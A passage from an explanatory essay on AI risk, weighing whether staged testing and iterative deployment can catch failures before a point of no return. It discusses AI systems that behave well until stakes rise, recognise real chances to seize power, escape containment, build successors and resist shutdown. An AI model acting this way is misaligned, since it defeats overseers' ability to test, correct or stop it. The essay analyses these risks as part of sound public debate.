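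Yudkowsky and Soares mainly dispute the third premise, that the record of one stage is evidence about the next. They imagine testing a colleague, Bob, as a possible dictator by making him mock dictator of a town. Good behavior there would reveal little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the job. Unlike the agent that waits for higher stakes, Bob need not be pretending. He may never have had a real opportunity to seize power, so even he may not know what he would do.

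A developer could try to trick a weaker AI into believing it had such an opportunity. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI fooled this way differs from one clever enough to recognise a real opportunity. Applying the weaker AI's test result to the cleverer AI would require a theory of how minds change as they become more capable, and nobody could have tested that theory in the conditions that matter.

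The fourth premise is that reviewers also act on what they notice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine that aliens offer humanity great wealth for making an interstellar delivery, but will destroy humanity if it fails. The plan relies on Newton's physics, which has passed a huge number of tests but has a few small anomalies, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Newton's physics fails at the speeds required, so a regulator would have to refuse permission because of those anomalies. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that a real regulator would recognise this. The September alert was a far easier case, and staff still took hours to stop the run.

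If an AI can overpower people, they can no longer stop it or undo what it has done. The fifth premise then fails completely, and finding the error at the next checkpoint would not help.

### The case for correcting along the way

Rogero quotes the philosopher William MacAskill's reply that most directions in which someone can fire a gun miss the target, but we learn little from that about how likely she is to hit it when she aims. MacAskill also asks why anyone should be confident that current work will fail, especially if safeguards allow more time for research and AI systems help with it. He doesn't see a case for thinking that only a global moratorium could make a difference.

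This is a good answer to anyone who argues only from the number of ways AI could go wrong. Rogero replies that the chance of hitting a target depends on how hard it is to hit and how well people can aim, and he thinks AI companies aim badly at an unusually hard target. That is a claim about the current state of research, so evidence can support or weaken it. He acknowledges that research on auditing AI systems might give people some chance of correcting course even after AI systems start improving themselves.

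OpenAI relies instead on iterative deployment, which means releasing models in steps and learning from each release. This process worked for the long-running model without anything close to a complete theory of the model.

The rocket comparison also makes AI development look more like a single launch than it has been so far. Companies have built a series of models, and they can change the next one or decide not to build it. But this objection holds only as long as people can still build another model after every failure.

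### Where the two sides disagree

Both sides can accept that current agents make correctable mistakes, and Rogero thinks most advocates of working with current methods also accept that there is a point of no return. They disagree about how soon it will come, whether people will recognise it in time, how much good behaviour carries over to an AI that could overpower people, and whether understanding will improve quickly enough.

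Watching the ticket company's agent for longer can't settle the question of carry-over. Better predictions of how models behave under new conditions would support OpenAI's position, particularly if they held across large increases in capability. Repeated surprises like those that led to the 2026 pauses support the critics, though all of those were recoverable.

The companies have moved somewhat closer to the objection. OpenAI says nobody can assume that safety will keep pace with capability. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that developers agree to cap their models' capabilities until they can monitor them better, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants to "slow down enough to navigate it safely" but thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Yudkowsky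 and Soares, however, think researchers should not push ahead at all.

The objection hardly applies to an agent that fixes login pages under tight permissions. The ticket company can switch it off, and although some of its worst mistakes would be irreversible for customers, they wouldn't stop people from correcting later mistakes. The objection applies more strongly to agents that can break out of the systems meant to contain them or that do much of the work of building their successors, and it applies fully to an AI that could prevent people from shutting it down.

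Agents that help build their successors are the most pressing case. Amodei says current models can't yet create their successors without human involvement but may be able to soon, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to develop later ones, much longer than the 24 hours it spent testing Mythos Preview before wide internal use. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. Staff could use the extra time to run longer and more varied tests, but they would still be testing the model before the point of no return.
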